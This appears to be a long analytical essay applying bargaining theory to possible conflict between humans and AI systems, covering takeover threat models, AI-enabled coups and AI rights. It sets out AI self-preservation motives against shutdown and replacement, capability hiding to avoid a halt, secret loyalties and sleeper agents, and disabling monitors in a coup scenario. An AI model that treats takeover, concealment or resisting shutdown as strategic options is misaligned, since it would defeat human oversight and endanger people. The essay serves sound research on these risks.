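Whether humans do better to wait depends on their starting chance of winning as well as on how far it falls. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.1, they would still do better to wait, because the first prize alone is worth more to them than an even chance at both. In a short game like this one, humans have the most reason to break off well before the two sides reach parity.

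### Faster and slower shifts

With only two periods, the AI can compensate humans for a bad future by giving them a good present. Over a long future, one period's concessions count for much less. Powell considers a prize that recurs indefinitely and shows that bargaining must break down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

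If power shifts only once and both sides care about the far future almost as much as the present, the declining side fights under one condition. The fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that would survive a fight, must be greater than the fraction the fight would destroy.

| Fraction of the prize that a fight destroys | Fall in humans' chance of winning above which they fight |
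|---|---|
| 5% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 40% | 67 percentage points |

Even large shifts in power are therefore easier to bargain over when fighting would destroy a lot. If humans start with an even chance of winning, they can lose at most 50 points, and they would fight over a loss that large only if the fight destroyed less than a third of the prize.

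A slow shift is easier to bargain over than a fast one because the declining side keeps getting a good share in the meantime. Suppose there are nine prizes, one in each period, and a fight settles all those that remain. If humans' chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after the first period and stays there, the AI can then expect to win 7.2 of the remaining eight prizes by fighting. That leaves humans 1.8 prizes if they wait, compared with 8.1 if they fight at once, before subtracting the damage from fighting. They will fight unless the damage to the two sides adds up to at least 6.3 prizes.

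If humans' chance of winning instead falls by 0.1 each period, the AI's best opportunity comes in the fifth period, when it has an even chance of winning the five remaining prizes. That chance is worth 2.5 prizes, so humans can count on about 6.5 of the nine, and peace is possible once the costs reach 1.6. The United States fits this pattern, having overtaken Britain over several decades without the two going to war. A research loop that doubled AI's strength every month would be much closer to the sudden case.

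Powell describes another reason to fight that doesn't depend on a shift in power. A side may attack because guarding against its rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. If people had to spend 3% of their income every year on containing AI systems, and a halt would cost them one year's income, containment would become more expensive than a halt after about 33 years.

### How the theory applies to AI

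In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies these ideas to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift in power: AI improves predictably with more data and compute, sometimes gains an ability suddenly, and may come to improve itself.

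Goldstein worries most about sudden gains. Historians of preventive war point to moments when a rival was about to finish a project, such as Russia's Trans-Siberian railway or the Iraqi reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. A declining power also has less time to find allies or make concessions when a rival rises quickly. But he notes that a rising power is less likely to demand new terms if it is content with the existing ones, for example because it gains from trade.

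Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI system that humans allow to improve itself a little would be a little stronger in the next negotiation, and a system that accepts an off switch would be weaker. Goldstein compares such disputes to the one over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground gained a military advantage. He sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement. Small steps might still be possible, since a limited improvement shifts power less than an unlimited one, but each step would leave humans with less to bargain with.

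Once a conflict started, it might also be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that holds back against an unrestrained enemy gets nothing, and one that goes all out against a restrained enemy gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. States often limit wars by relying on obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. But AI systems might have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and AI data centres might be inside human cities.

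Goldstein makes a good case that some of the conditions that usually support peace would be missing, but he doesn't estimate how likely war would be. He also assumes that the AI systems' goals conflict with humanity's, so his argument gives no reason to expect a conflict with well-aligned systems.

### Halting before the shift

Mohseni adds a second period to his model of exchange, with a more capable and more independent AI. Between the periods, humans can halt the transition and keep their current deal, and they do so if they expect a worse one afterwards. If they would halt at one level of AI independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level. Some of these halts are wasteful, because the more capable AI could have left both sides better off. The waste would disappear if the AI could commit in advance to giving humans a certain share later.

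The problem would also disappear if the AI cared enough about humans, because people would not need a promise. But in one of Mohseni's examples, a moderate amount of care makes the problem worse. He checked a grid of possible second periods for wasteful halts, again scoring the AI's care for people from 0 to 1.

| How much the AI cares about people | Second periods in which humans halt wastefully |
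|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

An AI that scores 0.8 gives people all the resources in the first period, while it is still weak. People then have more to lose when the AI becomes more capable, because those resources become more valuable to its own goal. The percentages depend on the grid and aren't probabilities. Still, the example is a reason not to treat good terms from a weak AI as a sign of good terms from a strong one.

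Halting is probably safer in Mohseni's model than it would be in practice. In the model, a halt always works and preserves today's deal, so humans lose only the gains they pass up. A real halt might fail, or it might stop one company while its competitors carried on. A halt that is wasteful in the model can still be the right choice for humans, because they were never offered the better deal in a form they could trust.

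### Trust or preempt

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI's choice between cooperating with humans and taking over. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step and values each step's reward at 99% of the previous one's. If it cooperates, humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at every step, and its future is worth about 50 units. If it takes over, its future is worth 99 units minus a one-off loss from the takeover. It therefore gains by taking over if that loss is less than about 49 units.

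Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and preempting it by shutting it down. If the AI would gain by fighting, humans who expect this will preempt, and an AI that expects them to preempt has no reason to cooperate. He concludes that peace is stable only if fighting would leave the AI worse off. Even then, humans might preempt out of suspicion. Suppose trusting the AI is worth 10 to them if it cooperates and −90 if it fights, while preempting is worth 0. They should preempt if they think the AI has more than a 10% chance of fighting, even if it is harmless.

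Saklakov's result depends heavily on the assumption that every takeover succeeds. If a successful takeover involved no losses but a failed one left the AI with nothing, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success to try it. If humans also cut the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% a step, cooperation would be worth about 91 units and the AI would need a 92% chance. With no risk of shutdown, it would never gain by taking over, so the threat of shutdown that protects humans also gives this AI its motive to attack.

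The game also leaves out bargaining, so it doesn't answer Fearon's question. An AI that would give up as much as 49 units to escape the risk of shutdown should be willing to give humans a lot in return for a lower risk. Saklakov's result holds only if something prevents that trade. One possible reason is that humans have a commitment problem of their own, because whoever holds the off switch can promise not to use it and later change their mind.

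### AI systems that are about to lose power

A particular AI system may be losing power even while AI as a whole gains it, because companies regularly replace their models and a successor might have different goals. If a system cared about what happened after its retirement, it would be in the same position as the humans in the two-period case, with some chance of getting its way now and almost none later.

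Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of seizing both prizes now and no chance once it is replaced. The attempt is therefore worth at most 0.1 to it. Humans could easily offer more than that today, provided it wanted something they could deliver before it was retired. If it wanted something done in the distant future, it would have to rely on a promise it could no longer enforce. Having little to lose, it might take the 5% chance. If ten generations of systems had the same motive and each had an independent 5% chance, the probability of at least one success would be about 40%.

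This argument holds only if AI systems have long-term goals that their successors don't share, and it gives no evidence that they do. A system that accepted retraining and replacement, as Anthropic hopes Claude will, would have no such motive. More hopefully, if a much stronger successor would leave both humans and today's AI systems with less influence, they share an interest in not building it too quickly.

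### Hidden strength

Private information can cause a fight even if nobody's power is changing. Suppose a fight would destroy a fifth of a prize worth 1, and humans don't know whether an AI system has a 20% or a 60% chance of winning. A weak system would accept 0.16 of the prize, but a strong one would fight if offered less than 0.48. If humans offer 0.48, they avoid a fight and keep 0.52. If they offer 0.16, they keep 0.84 when the system is weak and get a fight worth 0.32 to them when it is strong. If they think there is a 30% chance that it is strong, the low offer is worth about 0.68 to them on average, which is more than 0.52, so they would make it and accept a 30% risk of a fight. A strong system couldn't remove their uncertainty just by telling them it was strong, because a weak one could make the same claim.

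Goldstein expects humans and AI systems to disagree about their chances of winning a war more often than states do. They have never fought one, an AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it would be to win, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence differently. People who think of AI as just a tool might assume they couldn't lose. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, no division can satisfy both sides when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%, for example if each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning.

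A weak system that wants a better deal has reason to exaggerate its strength. But if humans halt any system they find to be highly capable, strong systems have reason to hide their ability. Mohseni shows that under such a rule, all highly capable systems would do so, whether or not they were aligned. He assumes that each system values being allowed to continue, that the downside of hiding is small enough, that alignment doesn't depend on ability, and that highly capable systems are fairly rare.

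Suppose 70% of highly capable systems are aligned and worth 10 each to humans, while the other 30% are misaligned and worth −40 each. A highly capable system is then worth −5 on average, so humans halt any they recognise. Weak systems are worth 2 each and make up 80% of the total. If all systems were honest about their capability, humans would gain 1.6 per system. If the highly capable ones hide and tests catch only a fifth of them, humans gain 0.8. When humans catch a system hiding, they learn that it is highly capable, but the chance that it is misaligned remains 30%.

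Mohseni concludes that the decision to halt a system shouldn't depend on its capability alone. In this example, hiding capabilities would stop being worthwhile if fewer than a fifth of highly capable systems were misaligned, because humans would then let such systems continue. Reliable tests of alignment would also help, since aligned systems could show what they can do without risking a halt. The result doesn't apply to a system that treats honesty as a firm rule or doesn't mind being halted.

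Researchers have already got language models to underperform deliberately on tests of their abilities. Even without such concealment, tests in 2026 left much room for disagreement. For example, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was far too uncertain to show who would win a conflict, or to set a precise level of ability at which to stop.

Better measurement wouldn't always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more certain of Hitler's aims and was unwilling to satisfy them. Better tests could likewise show people that they were about to lose most of their power, which would give them more reason to halt. Halting might be the right decision, but anyone who recommends better tests to avoid conflict should expect them to cause some halts as well as prevent some mistakes.

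### How AI differs from a state

AI systems differ from states in several ways that affect bargaining. A defeated state loses territory that it can't copy, but an AI system with hidden backups might survive the loss of a data centre. It would then risk less by fighting, which leaves a smaller surplus to bargain over. Humans who control a system can also run thousands of copies of it in simulated negotiations, which no government can do with a rival, and see which offers it accepts and which promises it breaks. These tests would reveal a good deal, though less if the system could recognise the simulation.

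Humans can also change an AI's goals by training it, whereas a state can rarely change what its rival wants. If humans could reliably train a system to care about people or to keep its word, they would have much less need for a bargain. But further training could also undo a promise, because the system that agreed to the terms may have different goals by the time it is strong enough to break them. It may also have been replaced by a successor that never agreed to anything. A treaty between states faces a similar risk when a government falls, but governments usually last longer than the few months that can pass between versions of an AI system.

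There may also be no single AI party to bargain with. Goldstein replies that AI systems could fight without a government, as guerrillas do in a civil war. They might also build one gradually, starting with strikes and shared research and moving on to common defence and taxes. He is probably right that a war doesn't require a government, but a lasting peace may need something like one. If humans made a deal with one group of AI systems, another group might ignore it. Saklakov conjectures that a single system with something to gain from a takeover could destabilise the rest. However, AI systems that can't coordinate are also less dangerous to humans.

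Humans are no more united. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war between states before one of them develops superintelligence. The United States might fear a Chinese lead more than it fears its own AI systems, and China might feel the same about an American lead. Each government could then see a halt to AI development as surrender to the other, even if the halt would protect humanity. A government or faction that expected to lose to its human rivals might rather make a deal with AI systems than join those rivals in opposing the AIs.

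## How deliberate misuse could turn into loss of control

A faction that makes a deal with AI systems to beat its human rivals is misusing AI, because it is deliberately using the systems to seize power. If the systems have their own goals and later stop needing the faction, the deal could end in loss of control. The faction might speed this up by giving the systems the robots, money and official positions that make its help unnecessary.

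### What each side lacks

During a period of rough parity, an AI system that sought power would have little money, legal standing or ability to act physically. It couldn't hold office, sign a contract in its own name or lawfully command troops. Ambitious people may have all of these and still lack labour and expertise. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. With enough capable AI systems, a would-be dictator would need far fewer of these people.

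Carlsmith's 2021 report lists four ways in which a misaligned AI system could get people to work for it. It could pay them, including those willing to break the law; promise them wealth, power, health or happiness; persuade them with tailored content, lies, or moral and ideological appeals; or coerce them with threats and blackmail. It might raise money by theft, investment or ordinary trade, and hide behind a shell company or pretend to be human. It might also back people already seeking power, such as political candidates or dictators.

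Some of these people wouldn't know that they were working for an AI system, so they couldn't ask for a share of power in return. Others might know and go ahead anyway. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than humans and getting them to work in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and help candidates win elections, but they would seize power if it got them more food. He expects some people would use them despite the danger, and candidates who refused would lose their Senate races to those who used them.

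The path from misuse to loss of control has five steps. Some rest on arguments, and others are assumptions.

| Step | Basis | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to seize power get access to very capable AI | Argued: few companies lead, and their executives have great authority over them | Wider access, or AI that refuses to help |
| The AI has long-term goals that these people don't share | Assumed: training could fail in this way, but it might not | Alignment |
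| The people and the AI help each other gain power | Argued: each has something the other lacks | Resistance from everyone else |
| The AI becomes able to do without the people | Assumed: robots and automated chip production would have to become good enough | A lasting need for something people supply |
| The AI stops deferring to them, and nobody else can correct it | Follows from the other steps if the people have removed the checks on the AI | Checks that survive the seizure of power |

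The argument that misuse could turn into loss of control assumes that the AI's goals differ from those of its human partners and that it becomes independent of them. If it shares their goals, they end up with a dictatorship, which is misuse without loss of control. If it never becomes independent, they keep some leverage over it. Showing that the first alliance is dangerous requires much weaker assumptions.

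### Coups without soldiers

Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Forethought describes three ways AI could remove this protection once it surpasses top experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking. AI systems could be openly loyal to one person or a small group, they could be secretly loyal to someone, or a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems.

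Open loyalty, which the authors call singular loyalty, could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one of their scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a dangerous standoff with a rival. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which takes priority. If he later orders the robots to do something illegal, they will sometimes obey when human soldiers might have refused. Loyal AI workers could also replace people who went on strike against the new regime.

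A secretly loyal AI system, like a human spy, appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they get the chance to act on it. So far this kind of deception has been easy to discover, and training it into a prominent system would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. That could change once AI does the research. A chief executive could then tell the AI systems doing the research to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. An army might test its robots thoroughly and still miss a secret loyalty that began years earlier in the systems that designed them. Forethought worries that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to its training data and code, though it doesn't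 claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one.

A small group could gain exclusive access to the leading AI systems if only a few projects can afford them, if one company pulls ahead once AI does its research, or if a government merges the projects into one. Within a company, automation would replace the many researchers who now need access to do their jobs. The few people left with access could hack the army's robots, build drones in secret or get much better political advice than their opponents. They wouldn't need to control most of the army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

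Each of these conditions makes the others easier to bring about. An openly loyal AI workforce could insert secret loyalties, and secretly loyal systems could deliberately do poor work for their master's rivals.

*AI-Enabled Coups* treats all this as a danger from AI much more capable than the systems of 2025. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos made the hacking route feel like a near-term threat, because it can find and exploit software weaknesses on its own and at scale. That is good evidence that one requirement for a coup by hacking has been met. But such a coup also needs automated forces for the hackers to take over, and in 2025 Forethought judged that military systems were neither autonomous nor common enough. Anthropic tightly restricted access to Mythos, which made it harder for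 criminals to use the model but also left a small number of people with an unusual hacking ability.

When Davidson announced the report, he said a coup of this kind would closely resemble an AI takeover. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, and it could use the same weapons and hacking to do so. In an AI takeover, the AI turns out to be misaligned and power-seeking and seizes power for itself, while in an AI-enabled coup, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them.

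A human coup that uses AI differs from an AI takeover in whose goals the AI serves, and the coup's leaders might be wrong about that. Forethought says that people might unwittingly attempt a coup with deceptively misaligned AI, meaning AI that only pretends to share their goals. Such a coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power from its leaders.

### A chief executive who cannot check

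The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes one such attempt. By July 2027, AI does most of the research at the fictional company OpenBrain, and the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to an AI system that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. The system tells him that a team of its copies could make all the company's AI secretly loyal to him if someone switched off certain monitors and gave the copies access to some databases. He pretends to be investigating spies and gets the remaining permissions from a few submissive employees.

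The government soon sets up a committee to oversee the company, and the chief executive loses his special access. This makes little difference because the AI that the committee oversees already serves him. It persuades the government to give the company its rivals' computing power, hides weaknesses in the code of autonomous weapons and quietly improves his public image. By the end, he makes the real decisions without having needed to use force, and the president's role is only ceremonial.

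Members of the AI Futures Project estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming AI itself does not take over. If an AI takeover were 30% likely, the overall chance would be 1.4% to 14%. These are guesses from a single team, and its members' estimates differ tenfold. The team thinks the chance is higher if it includes coups by small groups.

The scenario assumes that one company has a commanding lead and a power-hungry chief executive. It also assumes that developers succeed in giving AI the goals they intend, although nobody can confidently check what those goals are. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a tension here, since it is hard to see how developers could get the goals right without being able to check them. If they got them wrong, the chief executive could hardly tell, and he would have switched off the monitors that might have warned him.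 The AI Futures Project notes that a loyal AI and one that was exploiting him until it could turn on him would look basically identical from the outside.

The paper expresses the hope that this risk will deter people. It might deter a careful person, but the people most likely to try are those with the most misplaced confidence in their AI's loyalty. Someone about to lose his company to the government anyway would also have less to lose. The paper is more optimistic that a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, which it considers considerably easier than preventing misalignment.

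### When an AI hands power back

Readers of Forethought's report discussed online whether a coup would make an AI takeover more or less likely. One argued that a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevented one. Suppose an AI takeover has a 20% chance of happening and would destroy all the value of the future, while a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. A coup that was certain to prevent an AI takeover would then cut the expected loss from 20% to 10% of the future's value.

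Another participant replied that a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. The leader would have to trust AI to carry out the coup, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check, because most people would oppose what he was doing. He couldn't let many people look closely at his AI systems, whereas a legitimate government can ask courts, rival companies and thousands of specialists to watch its own. If misaligned AI would take power during the coup in every case where it would have done so later, the coup prevents none of those takeovers. The expected loss is then the original 20%, plus a tenth of the value in the other 80% of cases, or 28% in total.

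The participant who made this reply also thought that if AI seized a country and then handed power to the person who gave the order, that would be a sign alignment was going well. But a misaligned AI might also hand over power and wait, because a human figurehead could be useful, for example in dealing with other countries, while it gathered more power. The more likely a misaligned AI is to wait, the less reassuring the handover is. Suppose the chance that the AI is misaligned is 30% before the handover. If half of misaligned AIs would keep power at the first opportunity, seeing the handover lowers that chance to about 18%, but if only a tenth would, the chance falls only to about 28%.

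If a leader believes he is in charge of a country but an AI is almost certain to end up in control, it is unclear whether the country belongs to the human or the AI. Misuse could therefore turn into loss of control without any visible event. The leader might never find out if he never gave an order that the AI had reason to refuse.

### Who holds the chokepoint

A coup leader would be safer if he controlled something that the AI couldn't get elsewhere. Advanced chips are the usual candidate because few companies can make them, and many proposals for governing AI rely on controlling them. Mohseni shows that such control gives leverage only to the people who hold it.

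Suppose an AI that doesn't care about people needs chips so badly that it would give up half of all resources to get them. If one group owns all the chip factories, that group can bargain for a large part of that half. If two identical groups could each supply all the chips, they would undercut each other until the winner got no more than it would have had without a deal. The AI would need chips just as much, but not from either group in particular. Suppliers can avoid this by bargaining together, as a cartel does.

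People who supply nothing scarce are in the worst position. Mohseni computed an example in which a small elite controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI is indifferent, the elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. If everyone else also has less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown, they need the AI to care a great deal about them much earlier. Average welfare could hide this difference. If a tenth of the population became 20 times as well off and the rest lost half of what they had, the average would still rise to almost two and a half times its earlier level.

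Most people's welfare would then depend on how the elite treated them. Mohseni calls this "the alignment question, asked of people". The same question arises if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own. In his model, whoever controls the AI then takes the AI's place, and the number for how much the AI cares about humans becomes a measure of how much its controllers care about everyone else. Oil states are a discouraging precedent, since governments that depend little on taxes tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

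Control of chips also affects which people an AI seeking power would try to win over. If one group controls the supply, it can refuse to help the AI, which protects everyone, or make a deal at everyone else's expense. If many groups can each supply enough chips, the AI needs only one of them to agree. Requiring several groups with different interests to approve any large supply would be safer, because no single group could make a private deal. Once the AI could make its own chips, though, a group that had made a deal with it would have no more leverage over it than anyone else.

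### The misaligned coalition

In a talk he described as a provocation, Ngo said that all the speakers at the event seemed to agree on at least two kinds of risk, misuse and misalignment, and he proposed to stop distinguishing between them. His term "misaligned coalition" covers alliances that seek power illegitimately, whether the people or the AI systems are in charge.

His reason is that AI systems are changing from tools into agents. Misusing an agent mostly means telling it to do something on its own, and after that it may behave much like an agent that had the idea itself. Many of the technical problems of misuse also have a counterpart in loss of control.

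| Misuse | Misalignment | What both require |
|---|---|---|
| Users ask for harmful things | AI does harmful things unasked | Monitoring of what AI systems and their users do |
| Someone plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the AI's behaviour | AI behaves well until it sees a reason to switch to another plan | A search for inputs that radically change its behaviour |
| A user finds a jailbreak, a message that gets the AI to ignore its rules | One AI sends another a hidden message that leads it to do harm | A defence against such messages |

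For governments, Ngo thinks a group's size and position matter more than who leads it. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and they would have advanced AI whether or not companies released it for anyone to download. An open release might therefore mainly help people trying to defend themselves, although many people see biological weapons as a danger from terrorists, which is a reason against such a release. Misaligned AI also presents very different problems depending on whether it is on one server in the Bahamas, in a product with a million users, or throughout a major army.

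Ngo's coalitions therefore range from small ones, such as terrorist groups, to very large ones. People who fear the small ones worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear the large ones worry about it becoming too centralised. Ngo doesn't want AI safety to split into two camps over this, and hopes a single concept will help people deal with both dangers.

The concept is most useful in an emergency. If inspectors found a company secretly building an army of drones, they would have good reason to stop it whether the plan came from the chief executive or from the AI. But afterwards they would need to know whose plan it was, so that they didn't dismiss the chief executive and leave a culpable AI to find another partner, or retrain the AI and leave a culpable chief executive to give the same order to another one.

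Two real attacks were similarly ambiguous to their victims but had very different causes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which people directed its model Claude to hack into organisations. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing them to. The victims of either attack would have needed much the same defences. To prevent another, Anthropic had to find and block the people misusing its model. OpenAI had no such people to block, so it had to look at how it trained and contained its own agents.

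The espionage campaign fits Ngo's definition fairly well if spying counts as an illegitimate way to gain power, but the attack on Hugging Face fits badly because the group that carried it out had no human members. The two incidents show that both starting points are real, which was easier to doubt when Ngo gave his talk in 2024, but neither is a case of misuse turning into loss of control.

### Why the distinction still matters

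Misuse and misalignment have different causes, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Better techniques for making AI do what its operators want would reduce the risk of misalignment, but they would also make AI obey a would-be dictator more reliably. Few people would trust an obviously misaligned AI to help with a coup.

The danger of misuse might also last longer than the danger of misalignment. If researchers found a reliable way to align AI, most of the danger from misalignment would pass, but the danger of misuse would remain for as long as anyone controlled very powerful AI, since even a well-meaning controller could change their mind or be replaced by someone worse.

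The difference matters most in decisions about access. Giving many people access to advanced AI makes it harder for a small group to overpower everyone else, but it also makes it easier for terrorists and hostile states to use it. Forethought therefore recommends different access rules for different AI abilities.

| Ability | Who should have access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advice | The public where possible, otherwise many groups, including all political parties | It helps rivals keep each other in check |
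| Hacking | At first, only people who defend critical systems | They can repair weaknesses before attackers find them |
| AI research | The company's employees and its auditors | They can look for secret loyalties |
| Weapons development | Few people, under the oversight of several government bodies | Wide access would be dangerous, but so would leaving it to one person |

These rules are sensible, but they depend on developers being able to separate the abilities. A general system that gives excellent strategic advice may also be good at hacking, and its developer would then have to rely on safeguards to offer one ability without the other.

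Deciding how obedient AI should be is also hard. Forethought wants autonomous military systems to help prevent coups by judging for themselves whether an order is legal, and by refusing some orders even when a commander insists. But people also want AI to accept correction, so that they don't lose control of it. A robot army that refused illegal orders would protect the constitution, but it would be out of control if it misread the law and refused a legal one. Forethought suggests giving people a hard-coded remote off switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. That would help with both dangers as long as no one person held all the switches, because someone who did could disable the robots that refused to join a coup.

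Many other measures help in both cases. Checks for hidden goals can reveal a secret loyalty as well as misalignment, and strong computer security protects AI from dishonest executives as well as foreign spies. A determined leader might remove such safeguards. But Forethought expects many leaders to be opportunists, who would seize power if they found they easily could but wouldn't spend years preparing to do so, so even removable safeguards might stop them.

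### Whether a human ruler would be better

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans against the common assumption that a human takeover would be better than an AI one. He argues that current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people because of how companies train them. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from both during their lives. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch an AI system far more closely than any society can watch its members.

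But the people and AI systems that would actually take over are likely to be worse than average, and they are the ones to compare. An AI takeover would mean that training had failed in at least one important way. AI values are also harder to predict than human ones, so the worst AI values might be worse than the worst human ones even if AI values were better on average. Davidson thinks that a takeover would be better evidence of an AI's unwillingness to accept correction than of its other values. An AI might have learned to care about people without learning that it shouldn't seize power on their behalf.

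He expects people who seize power to be unusually self-obsessed and callous. They might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is much less likely in AI. A human ruler could make disastrous mistakes that a more intelligent AI would avoid, though this matters less if the ruler takes advice from AI. He notes in favour of human rulers that most people value ordinary things such as friendship and happiness, and that a dictator with almost unlimited wealth and nothing left to fear would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

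The weakest part of the argument is the step from current AI to future AI. Davidson himself points out that companies may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward completing them and have little to do with kindness. The attack on Hugging Face is another reason for caution, because OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems even though AI companies train their models to be polite and helpful in conversation. The evidence about human dictators is stronger, and it is unfavorable. A dictator's death has often given a country another chance, but a dictator with advanced AI might be able to keep his goals in force long after he dies.

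Neither kind of takeover would leave most people with a share of power. Which one would be worse matters mainly when a measure reduces one danger and increases the other. Merging all advanced AI development into a single government project, for example, might make it harder for AI systems to escape but easier for the project's head to stage a coup. Someone who thinks a human takeover would be a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should accept up to ten percentage points of extra coup risk to remove one point of AI takeover risk, while someone who agrees with Davidson shouldn't accept even one point.

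## Legal rights, contracts and deals with AI systems

An AI system with its own goals has no lawful way to pursue them today, because it can't own money, sign a contract or sue. It can only obey, resist, or help someone who will break the rules for it. Several proposals would give AI systems another option by letting them make agreements with people.

| Proposal | What each side gets | Who enforces it | When it stops binding |
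|---|---|---|---|
| Rights to contract, own property and sue | AI gets computing power; people get its work | Courts and police, which people run at first | When AI would gain more by force than by trade |
| One legal system for people and AI | Each side keeps what it owns | Increasingly, AI systems | When AI can take people's property without endangering its own |
| Deals with early AI systems | AI gets money, some of it later; people get disclosure and help | Trustees, and the company's concern for its reputation | When AI could do better by trying to take over |

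### Why both sides would attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein, the philosopher who applied theories of war to AI, argue that present law pushes people and AI towards conflict. Under this law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has good reason to delete or retrain the first. If the AI resists, the police will help the company. The company benefits from the shutdown, but the AI may retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company.

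Like Goldstein's work on war, their model covers AI that is strategic, only moderately powerful and has goals that conflict with people's. Each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. Humans could attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their own goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
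| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it reflects four assumptions: winning is valuable, fighting destroys resources, attacking is better than having to defend, and two attacks destroy more than one.

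Threatening the AI with legal penalties wouldn't help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might not help either, because there may be too little to divide between the AI and the humans who exploit it. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, the right could guarantee the AI 1,500 of that for obeying and leave humans 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than fight for 1,000, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone for 3,000. But if the attack is worth only 3,999, no split works, because the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since humans would always do better by breaking it.

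Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. An AI system that willingly accepted correction wouldn't be in this game, because it wouldn't count a shutdown as a defeat.

### Many small trades

A contract between humans and AI systems not to fight would be worthless, since the winner could destroy or take over the courts. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems make ordinary contracts, such as an agreement to design a vaccine in return for computing power. Each would be small enough for a court to enforce.

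Without enforcement, a buyer or seller who goes first may get nothing in return, so both refuse to trade and each gets a payoff of 1. If courts make whoever breaks the contract pay damages, cheating yields only 2, while an honest trade yields 3. The AI also needs property rights so that it can keep its earnings, and the right to sue for damage so that people can't threaten it instead of offering it a deal.

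In this model, each side gains 3 from a trade, while a successful attack gains the attacker 5,000. The two sides can trade repeatedly, but an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, so peace becomes the better choice.

That total leaves out any preference for having things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just mean trade needed more rounds to beat attack, but it could also make trade worse than attack no matter how many rounds there were. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000. For trade to beat attack, the loss would have to be less than 0.06% per trade. The risk that the relationship will end has the same effect, so an AI that saw a 0.1% chance of humans turning on it at each trade would do better to attack first. Larger gains from each trade would solve this problem.

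The model also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000, no matter when it attacks. In reality, an attacker might keep all its own earnings and seize the other side's too. Trade would then make each side a more tempting target as it made both richer.

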